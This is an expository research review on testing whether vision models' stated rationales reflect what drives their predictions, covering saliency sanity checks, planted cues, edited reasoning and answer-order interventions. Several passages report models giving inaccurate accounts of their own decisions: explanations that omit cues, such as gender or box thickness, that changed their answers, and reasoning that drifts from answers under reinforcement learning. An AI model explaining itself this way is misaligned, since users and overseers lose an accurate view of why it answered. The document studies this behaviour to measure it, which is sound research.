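Random text improved accuracy as much as real descriptions did. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging several versions of a sentence, which gives a more robust vector for the category. They also tried replacing the average with the single best-matching description. This should have helped if the classifier recognised a waffle by its grid pattern, but accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP.

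The last row of the table, however, is evidence that CLIP doesn't ignore what the text says, because using another category's descriptions reduced accuracy to below that of the bare name. The effect varies a lot between datasets. Accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.6% on satellite images and from 63.1% to 59.6% on ImageNet, but stayed at 52.5% for bird species.

Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that the descriptions have no influence. Roth and colleagues found that real descriptions changed more of CLIP's predictions than random text did, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. A description that corrects one prediction and spoils another leaves average accuracy unchanged, but it was part of the reason for both predictions. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to sentences that already contained random text and a general word such as "food" also raised accuracy slightly, from 59.47% to 60.21%.

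Li and colleagues used the same test to show that their training gives the reasons some work to do. On ImageNet, with Menon and Vondrick's descriptions:

| | CLIP | Ordinary further training | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real descriptions | 63.1% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| Random strings | 63.3% | 68.6% | 68.3% |

Only their model got worse with random strings, by 2.2 points. A model given ordinary further training on the same reasons, as text, improved slightly. The difference is therefore probably real, and not just the result of random strings confusing a model that has learned from well-formed reasons. It is also small, since their model kept 97% of its accuracy when the descriptions meant nothing. Giving each category another category's descriptions would be a harder test, because the text would still look like a reason.

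#### What the Bayes-rule check can detect

Rasekh and colleagues' Bayes-rule check is supposed to show whether "because" makes the category depend on the reason. For a picture x, a category c and a reason r, the ratio

P(c | x) P(r | c, x) / (P(r | x) P(c | r, x))

should be 1. The ratios between 4 and 6 that they found for "because" sentences probably reflect the number of reasons per category, but those were the results at one setting only. The setting, which they call the temperature, is a number that multiplies the similarities before the softmax. Low values make all options almost equally likely. CLIP's own multiplier can be as high as 100.

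| Multiplier | "Because", CIFAR-10 | New method, CIFAR-10 | "Because", SUN | New method, SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.68 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 7.52 | 1.10 | 5.99 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 33.23 | 1.85 | 66.23 | 25.76 |

Rasekh and colleagues consider the low settings more valid, and their new method looks nearly perfect at those settings. But a correctly normalised method will almost always do well at 0.5, because it gives each of C categories a probability of about 1/C and each of R reasons about 1/R, so the ratio is about 1 regardless of what the sentences contain. At 50, which is closer to how CLIP normally works, the new method is still more consistent than "because", but its ratio on SUN is far from 1.

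A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the reason affects the category. If a model ignored the reason, P(c | r, x) would equal P(c | x), P(r | c, x) would equal P(r | x), and the ratio would be 1. The check only detects inconsistent probabilities, and the probabilities can be consistent even when the reason has no effect. A more informative test would keep the picture fixed, change the reason, and measure how much the category's probability changes.

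### The right region but the wrong property

Suppose a picture belongs to a category if it contains a large cube, and all the large cubes in the training pictures happen to be gray. A model can then classify the training pictures correctly by detecting large gray objects. Its heat map falls on the cube, as it would for a model that detects large cubes. The two models' answers differ only when a test picture contains a large blue cube or a large gray ball.

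No region score can distinguish these two models on the training pictures, because the masks for "gray", "large" and "cube" contain the same pixels. IoU, RMA and average precision therefore give a map the same score for each of the three reasons.

*Right for the Right Concept* (2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans, a dataset with built-in misleading features, to study such errors. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) The paper argues that visual explanations are not enough when a task requires understanding the decision in terms of concepts. It proposes a model that represents each object by its properties, so that a person can reject the model's use of a cube's color but accept its use of the shape, and can correct the model on many pictures with a single rule. These models also learned misleading features, so describing a decision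 in terms of object properties makes this kind of error visible but doesn't prevent it.

Bird benchmarks have the same limitation. The heat map for "yellow beak" can highlight the beak because of the word "beak", even if "yellow" had no effect. An easy check would be to draw a second map for "blue beak". If the two maps had the same values on a yellow beak, the first map would be evidence that the model detected a beak, but not that it detected the color.

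Region scores can still reveal shortcuts outside the object, such as grass behind a cow or a hospital's marker on an X-ray, but only if the heat map accurately shows which parts of the image the model used.

### When the heat map misdescribes the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a heat map depends on the model at all. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the map at each stage. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. In the second, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. It memorised over 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

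Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the category's score, and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

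The result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank image, depended on how the maps were compared. In the map for a picture of a junco, the bird's shape stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers. Someone judging the maps by eye would have missed that randomization had scrambled which values were positive and which were negative. This scrambling reduced the rank correlation between the signed maps to about zero.

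The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier. In a picture of a bird against a clear sky, nearly all the edges are on the bird, so an edge detector would put most of its map there. That map would pass Wang and colleagues' 50% rule and count as RR when paired with any correct prediction.

#### Objections to the randomization tests

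Later work showed that a method can also fail or pass these tests for the wrong reasons. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise does very well. Adebayo and colleagues had measured the similarity of two maps, A and B, partly with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

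Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that draws random dots would therefore pass the test easily. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after a network's weights are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the layers above can make the network respond to it, so the lake should stay blank on the map. Some networks have connections that carry signals around a layer. Randomizing one layer in such a network left its scores for 1,000 categories strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed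 much either.

A different kind of test reversed the ranking. Binder and colleagues replaced parts of each picture with a blurred copy and checked whether the prediction changed most where the map had its highest values. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomization test, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used artificial pictures of two objects, only one of which determines the label. It compared a network that had learned to name one object, a network that had learned to name the other, and a random network. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, with maps that highlighted the object that determined the label. Researchers using this design know in advance what a trained network has to use, whereas in ordinary photographs, as the paper points out,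 nobody knows the correct map.

Researchers still use randomization tests, but they compare the maps more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) ran the test on a vision transformer, the type of network that many versions of CLIP use. After full randomization, the top tenth of patches in the model's built-in maps overlapped with the originals by only 0.109, about what chance would give, so the maps had changed almost completely in the places that mattered most. Judged by cosine similarity alone, which was still 0.963, the maps would have clearly seemed to fail the test.

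*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that passing the randomization tests is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Binder and colleagues' examples suggest that passing is necessary only when the randomization changes what the network responds to. Tests that cover or remove parts of the picture also have problems, because their results depend on how large the altered patches are, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks confidence in the predicted category or the true one (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026).

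#### Why outlining the object is not a test

Choosing the heat map that best outlines the object, as Li and colleagues did, assumes that the model relies on the object. Suppose a model recognises cows from the animal itself in 70% of pictures and from the grass in the other 30%. A perfectly faithful method marks the cow in 70% of the pictures, while a method that always outlines the most prominent object marks it in all of them. Choosing by overlap with the cow will favour the second method, and its maps will make it look as if the model never uses grass.

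*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026), a study of chest X-rays and pet photographs, has the same ambiguity. Cedro and Chlebus drew maps for 11 networks with five methods and defined explanation quality as agreement with an expert's mask. One measure selects the highest-ranked pixels, as many as there are in the mask, and calculates the share that fall inside it. For X-rays of collapsed lungs, that share was between 1% and 3%, although most of the networks detected the condition fairly well.

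Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the marked regions. If so, the maps are accurate and the fault is in the networks, yet Cedro and Chlebus's definition would still count the explanations as poor. The maps could also be close to noise. The masks cover 1.4% of the image on average, so a random ranking would score about 1.4%. Neither the networks' accuracy nor the maps' overlap with the masks helps to decide between these possibilities.

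In the same study, pretraining usually made the maps depend more on the network's learned weights but didn't consistently improve their agreement with the masks. A map can therefore become more sensitive to the model's weights without looking any better to an expert.

### Is agreement with human reasons worth measuring?

Whether a rationale is correct and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer are separate questions. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) treats a sound argument for the right answer as independent of how a model reached that answer, and Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to conflate the two. Researchers may therefore still have reason to measure correctness as well as faithfulness, even though a correct rationale can come from a look-up, a random-looking sentence or an edge detector.

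*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up by the same two researchers, treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. People may explain something to teach, assign blame, check that someone has understood, or persuade. An explainer who aims to convince will try to do so whether or not the prediction is right. The paper therefore considers the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

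This objection is serious because people may not examine an explanation before they trust it. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people accepted predictions more readily when an explanation came with them, often without looking at it closely. Plausible rationales help such people only if wrong predictions tend to come with less plausible ones, which was not the case in Lee and colleagues' study of persuasive images.

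Marasović and colleagues defend a different goal. They define a rationale as the explanation a person would give for the same behavior, so human judgment is the right standard for it. Some reasons also can't be shown by highlighting part of an image. In one of their examples, a man points at someone to tell the waitress who ordered the pancakes. A heat map can mark his hand and the plates, but it can't show that the waitress doesn't know whose order is whose. They acknowledge that convincing rationales can make an unreliable model seem reliable, and recommend models in which the rationale helps produce the prediction.

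Another argument for measuring agreement is that a correct rationale can justify a label regardless of how the model chose it. A birdwatcher who reads "Western Grebe, because it has red eyes" can compare the bird's eyes with a field guide. If the eyes are red and similar species have dark ones, the birdwatcher has a good reason to accept the label, even if the classifier recognised the bird by the lake.

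An engineer who wants to use the same classifier in a zoo can't rely on that rationale. The grebe may stand on concrete there, so the engineer needs to know whether the label depends on the eyes or on the water. The birdwatcher needs a rationale that is true and distinctive, which can be measured with a good reference, but the engineer needs one that is faithful, and there is no agreed way to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use substitute measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can differ between tasks and models.

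## Testing whether the rationale drives the answer

Suppose two classifiers give the same labels and rationales for every photograph in a test set. Both give "red eyes" as the reason for "Western Grebe", but one recognises the bird by its eyes and the other by the lake. Comparing their rationales with reference rationales can't distinguish the classifiers, because their outputs are identical. Darkening the eyes but not the lake can distinguish them, because only the first classifier's answers will change.

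Saying that a model answered "grebe" because of the eyes implies that it might have answered differently if the eyes had been different. Unaltered pictures can't show whether that is true, which is the strongest argument for testing rationales by intervention. A heat map might differ between the two classifiers, but researchers would still have to change the pictures to check the map's accuracy. Intervention also needs no reference rationale, so errors in a reference can't affect the result.

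The crudest test is to remove or replace the image. *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist) compares models' answers to medical questions when they receive the real image, a blank one or one from another question. It counts the cases in which a model describes visual findings although its answer doesn't depend on the image, so those findings can hardly be the reason for the answer. More selective changes to the image, the prompt or the rationale can show which evidence mattered.

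### Planting a cue

Balasubramanian and colleagues took 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photograph is closer to the camera and added cues unrelated to distance. The text cues were a hint that named an option, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right arrangement.

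Each question has two versions, one where the cue favours the right answer and one where it favours the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between them shows how strongly the cue influences the model. To calculate how often models admit to a cue, the researchers used only the pairs that the model answered correctly with the helpful cue and incorrectly with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 then sorted the explanations into those that relied on the cue, those that mentioned it but set it aside, and those that never mentioned it. Only the first group counted as faithful.

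Ordinary chat models and models that had learned to reason by imitating worked examples almost never mentioned a cue in their rationales, however large its effect. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, mentioned cues much more often. But they mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object.

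The researchers found a similar contrast with two existing photo collections. When models had to tell water birds from land birds, all of them acknowledged using the surroundings at substantial rates. When they had to judge whether a celebrity's hair was blond, none acknowledged using the person's gender, although many mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models acknowledge a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, explanations are least likely to reveal the shortcuts that people would most object to.

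An explanation that omits a cue may still be faithful if the cue made no difference. Counting only flipped answers largely avoids this problem, but some answers flip by chance. A model that guesses on both versions of a question will flip with the cue in a quarter of the pairs and against it in another quarter, so the flips against the cue give a rough estimate of the noise. If 30 pairs flip with the cue and 10 against it, about 10 of the 30 are probably chance, and a model whose explanations were always faithful would mention the cue in only about 20. The published rates at which models mention the cue don't include this correction, but chance flips could not explain rates near zero.

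Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way on questions about chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. Their cues included a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image. Proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4% on attribution, which measures whether an explanation credits what influenced the answer. Their scores on clinical fidelity were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. So explanations of similar clinical quality can differ widely in whether they disclose an influence.

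Four radiologists checked the automatic scores. The rank correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.67 for attribution and 0.39 for fidelity, so the difference between the models in attribution, which is the larger one, is also better supported. Moll and colleagues also found that even when an explanation acknowledges a cue, the rest of it may not be grounded in the X-ray.

### Wrong captions and wrong reasoning

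Another approach is to give the model a false statement and check whether its explanation and answer still agree. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five models that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning. The questions required simple visual skills such as counting and judging spatial relations.

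In one version of the test, a caption before the question suggests a wrong answer. In another, the researchers write the beginning of the model's reasoning, including a false statement, and the model continues from there. A language model then reads the reasoning and decides whether its conclusion matches the final answer. This is easier than comparing an explanation with a picture, and three judge models all agreed in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset.

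False captions and false reasoning both lowered accuracy substantially. When a model answered correctly despite the false reasoning, its text often still argued for the wrong answer. The models that best kept their accuracy also had the most mismatches between text and answer, even without added false text. A model can therefore stay accurate despite false reasoning because its answer depends little on what it has written.

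The researchers also replaced the reasoning with a filler sentence. Across five models and five datasets, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.25 points. The written reasoning therefore did little for overall accuracy on these questions, although individual answers could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

To see how the mismatches develop, Zhao and colleagues trained the Qwen model themselves. The reward was 0.1 for following the required format and 1 if the answer was also right, so the content of the reasoning did not affect it. During training, accuracy rose but the reasoning generally became less likely to support the answer. Rewarding the model only when its answer was right and its reasoning supported that answer helped keep the reasoning and answer consistent. However, results varied greatly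 between training runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between training datasets.

A mismatch between the written reasoning and the answer is good evidence that the reasoning didn't determine the answer. A match is weaker evidence that it did, because a model may generate reasoning to fit an answer it has already reached.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, lost less accuracy, and their reasoning matched their answers more often. The comparison is not exact because outsiders can't write the beginning of these models' reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues instructed them in the prompt to start from the false statement.

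#### Are the altered inputs too strange?

One objection to intervention tests is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the model's training, so its reaction may reveal little about how it normally works. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by adding such inputs to the training. In 40% of cases, they accompanied the question with a caption or a beginning to the reasoning, either of which could be correct or incorrect. They included correct text because a model given only incorrect text could learn to do the opposite of whatever the text suggested.

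After this training, accuracy with wrong captions was close to normal. Unfamiliarity may therefore have caused much of the earlier drop, though the model may also have learned a new skill. Wrong reasoning remained harder to overcome, and agreement between reasoning and answers still declined. When the researchers combined this training with the reward for agreement, the model tended to learn to follow helpful text instead of judging whether it was true.

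*Mixed Signals* reports that when a text and an image conflict, models tend to favour the text on simple questions and the image on more complex ones. Depending on the model and task, the balance ranged from 57 percentage points in favour of the image to 85 in favour of the text.

### Editing the rationale

A more direct test is to change the model's own reasoning and see whether its answer changes to match. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, and questions about X-rays and other scans. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the model's reasoning and gives the answer that the new text implies. For example, if a model wrote that the heart looks enlarged and answered "yes" to a question about enlargement, the edited reasoning might describe a heart of normal size, which implies "no". The test uses only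 edits that imply a different answer from the model's own.

The edited text was labeled as evidence, attributed to someone, or put where the model's own reasoning would normally go, so that the model only had to add the answer. The table shows how often the answer changed to the one the edit implied.

| How the edited text appears | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| In place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
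| As "Evidence", with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As "Evidence", without that instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| As "Your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

On a yes-or-no question, any changed answer will agree with the edited reasoning, even if the change was random, so the test needs a control for random changes. When Bhowal and colleagues reworded the reasoning without altering its clinical content, at most 3.3% of answers changed, so the content of the edits mattered.

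The results also depended on how the researchers presented the text. LLaVA-Med followed the same edits more than four times as often when the edits replaced its reasoning as when they were labeled as its earlier finding. A single figure for how much a model depends on its reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers inserted the text.

Inserting text can change a model's behaviour even when the text is unedited. When MedGemma received its own unaltered reasoning as evidence, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.8%. Bhowal and colleagues therefore compared the answers the models gave with edited text to those they gave with unedited text inserted in the same way.

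#### Can the rationale change the answer, or does the answer need it?

Balasubramanian and colleagues object that editing a rationale assumes that the answer depends only on the rationale. Something else inside the model may produce both the rationale and the answer. For example, a model might detect an enlarged heart, write that the heart is enlarged, and answer "yes" directly from what it detected. Editing the text then creates a conflict that would not normally arise, and the model may answer according to the edited text.

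Bhowal and colleagues' results are compatible with this. LLaVA-Med gave the same answer from the image alone as with its original reasoning in 89.5% of the cases they tested, and MedGemma did so in 82.0%. The reasoning could often override the image, but most answers would have been the same without it. Editing the rationale tests whether it *can* change the answer, while removing it tests whether the answer needed it.

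A model's answer can depend on a rationale that is false. When MedGemma was given edited reasoning as evidence, its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6%, and 172 of its 374 right answers became wrong. A model that always followed its reasoning would get a perfect score on the editing test even if the reasoning was false every time.

How often the models followed an edit also depended on the type of detail changed. When their own reasoning was replaced with the edited version, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits about whether a finding was present, and MedGemma followed 74.3%. When the edit swapped left and right, LLaVA-Med followed only 5 of 29 and MedGemma only 18 of 38. The left-right samples are small, but they suggest that a model may name a side of the body in its explanation without using it to answer.

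### Editing the evidence in the picture

Lee and colleagues left the rationale alone and edited the evidence it cited. After a model has judged whether a picture is persuasive, GPT-5 turns the model's rationale into an instruction to weaken the evidence for that judgment. An image-editing program then carries out the instruction. If a model calls a picture persuasive because of a smiling family, for example, the program might remove the smiles. Lee and colleagues compare the probability of the model's original judgment before and after the edit:

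Δ = log P(ŷ | I, m) − log P(ŷ | I′, m)

Here ŷ is the original judgment, m is the message, and I and I′ are the original and edited pictures. The model passes if Δ is above zero, which means the judgment has become less probable.

Any decrease counts as a pass, so a model would pass about half the time if the edits moved its probabilities at random. The useful baseline is therefore about 50%, not zero. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and training, the pass rate was close to that baseline for both controls, at 46.1% with random edits and 49.1% with visible edits meant to leave the persuasiveness unchanged. It was 66.7% with edits to the cited evidence.

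The edits also didn't always work. Three people compared the original and edited pictures, and in 131 of 175 pairs (74.9%) the majority found that the persuasiveness had shifted as intended. If a model responded correctly to every successful edit and at random to the rest, it would pass 0.749 + 0.251 × 0.5 = 87% of the time, so 87% could be the best score this test allows.

Training on written rationales lowered the average pass rate from 75.1% to 65.7%, even though it made the rationales fit the pictures and the answers better. Most of the drop came from one model, LLaVA, which fell from 79.5% to 57.2%, while Gemma rose from 63.4% to 69.3%. With a different image editor, Gemma gained 1.9 points instead of 5.9, so small differences between models may partly reflect the editor.

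The controls don't rule out that the model is responding only to how persuasive the picture is. Removing the cited evidence also makes the picture more or less persuasive to people, and a model that is good at judging persuasiveness should respond to that change regardless of its stated rationale. A stricter control would weaken equally important evidence that the rationale did *not* cite. If the model reacted just as strongly, the rationale would not have identified what mattered most. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't establish that a decision causally relies on the stated rationale.

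### Putting the answer first

A chat model generates text in order, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't have influenced that answer. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) asked models for the answer first in one condition and the rationale first in the other, with otherwise identical instructions. Their consistency score is the share of questions that get the same answer in both orders.

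A model that ignores its rationale would be perfectly consistent, because writing the rationale first would not change its answer. High consistency therefore does not by itself show that explanations reflect the model's reasoning, though some researchers take it as a sign that they do. In one test, LLaVA-1.5 had to choose which of two images matched a caption. It was 98.7% consistent but only 0.8% accurate, because it nearly always chose the first image and the second was correct.

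A change of answer is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily come from the content of the rationale. These are the results for a Qwen model on the same task:

| Correct image | Right, rationale first | Right, answer first | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71.5% | 42.5% | 66.5% |
| Second | 55.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% |

Putting the answer before the rationale lowered accuracy by 29 points when the first image was correct and raised it by 27 points when the second was. Average accuracy hardly changed (63.5% with the rationale first and 62.5% with the answer first). If the wrong answers named the other image, the main effect was that the model chose the second image more often. Some differences may also come from formatting, since the rationale-first outputs broke the required format more often and were harder to score.

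The order of the rationale and answer had a larger effect on visual entailment, where the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence. For pictures that contradicted the sentence, the Qwen model's F1 score was 79.2% with the rationale first and 52.1% with the answer first. After training on written explanations, the scores were 87.4% and 88.4%, respectively, and consistency on these pictures rose from 58.1% to 93.5%. Liang and colleagues see this as better alignment between explanations and predictions. It could equally mean the model no longer needed the rationale to find the answer.

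The effect of reasoning before answering depends on the task. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in seven Qwen models. Reasoning raised accuracy for all seven on a mathematics test, by up to 20 points, but lowered it for six of them on a test of spatial perception. Recognising an object is probably closer to the perception test, so a classifier's written rationale may contribute little to its answer even if the rationale is correct.

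### Pictures with known causes

Removing one feature from an ordinary photograph without disturbing others is hard. *FunnyBirds* (2023) avoids this problem by generating its pictures. It contains 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, so removing one of these parts never turns it into a different valid species. The generator can leave out any part and redraw the rest of the scene, and it records which pixels belong to each part.

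Researchers can then compare an explanation with the effect of removing each part. Suppose that removing the beak lowers the score for the predicted species by 40% and removing the tail lowers it by 2%. An explanation that ranks the tail above the beak is wrong about the model, even if the species has a distinctive tail. Researchers who control the generator can also include birds with missing parts in the training pictures, so that the altered test pictures resemble some of them.

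Knowing how the generator defines a species isn't enough to know what a classifier uses. If only one species has a hooked beak, a classifier can identify it by the beak and ignore the other four parts. The removal test is still necessary, but here it can be much cleaner than with photographs. Its results may not carry over to real birds, whose parts vary more and whose surroundings offer many more shortcuts.

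*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) instead uses real X-rays on which experts have marked the region that shows a finding, and asks the model whether there is evidence of that finding. An image-editing model then alters the region, and the benchmark keeps only the cases in which the edits show that the region drives the model's prediction. If a heat map misses the region in one of these cases, it has missed something the model used.

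This selection makes the benchmark suitable for comparing explanation methods, but not for measuring how often a model uses the right evidence. If a model recognises a disease from a hospital's marker and editing the lung in the image has no effect, the benchmark excludes the case.

### Reporting the result beside PT and IR

Intervention results are easiest to interpret when researchers report them separately for each of the four outcomes. The invented classifier from the first section, for example, has RR = 40, RW = 30, WR = 10 and WW = 20. For each picture, a researcher removes the evidence the rationale cites and records whether the prediction changes. As a control, the researcher repeats the test, this time removing an equally large region the rationale doesn't cite.

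| Outcome | Pictures | Changed, cited evidence removed | Changed, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 40 | 22 | 4 |
| RW | 30 | 21 | 3 |
| WR | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| WW | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 10 |

PT stays at 57% and IR at 80% because the test doesn't alter the original outcomes. Predictions changed in 60% of pictures when the cited evidence was removed, compared with 10% for the control.

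The RR row matters most to someone who wants the classifier to be right for the right reason. Of the 70 correct predictions, 22 (31%) had a correct rationale and changed when the cited evidence was removed. Judging by the control, about 4 of those 22 would probably have changed after any edit of that size, which leaves about 18 (26%), less than half of PT.

In the other 18 RR cases, the prediction stayed the same. The rationale may have been unfaithful, or the classifier may have had a second good reason for its answer, since a grebe without red eyes still has its bill and plumage. Recording how far the predicted category's probability falls, as well as whether the label changes, would catch cases in which the eyes contributed but weren't essential.

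In the RW row, 21 of the 30 predictions changed. In most of these cases, the classifier seems to have used the wrong evidence it cited, such as the lake. Those rationales are incorrect but probably faithful, so an engineer can use them to find what to fix. If the predictions had not changed, the engineer would have had to look elsewhere for the cause.

A second hypothetical classifier has the same counts for the four outcomes but looks up its rationales from the label. Removing the cited evidence changes 5 of its 40 RR predictions, and the control changes 4. Its PT and IR are identical to the first classifier's, but there is almost no evidence that it uses the reasons it gives.

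A difference that large would be clear even with 40 pictures, but smaller ones would not. The first classifier's 22 out of 40 is 55%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The 70% in its RW row has a similar margin, so these 100 pictures are too few to show whether the classifier depends more on its wrong reasons than on its right ones.
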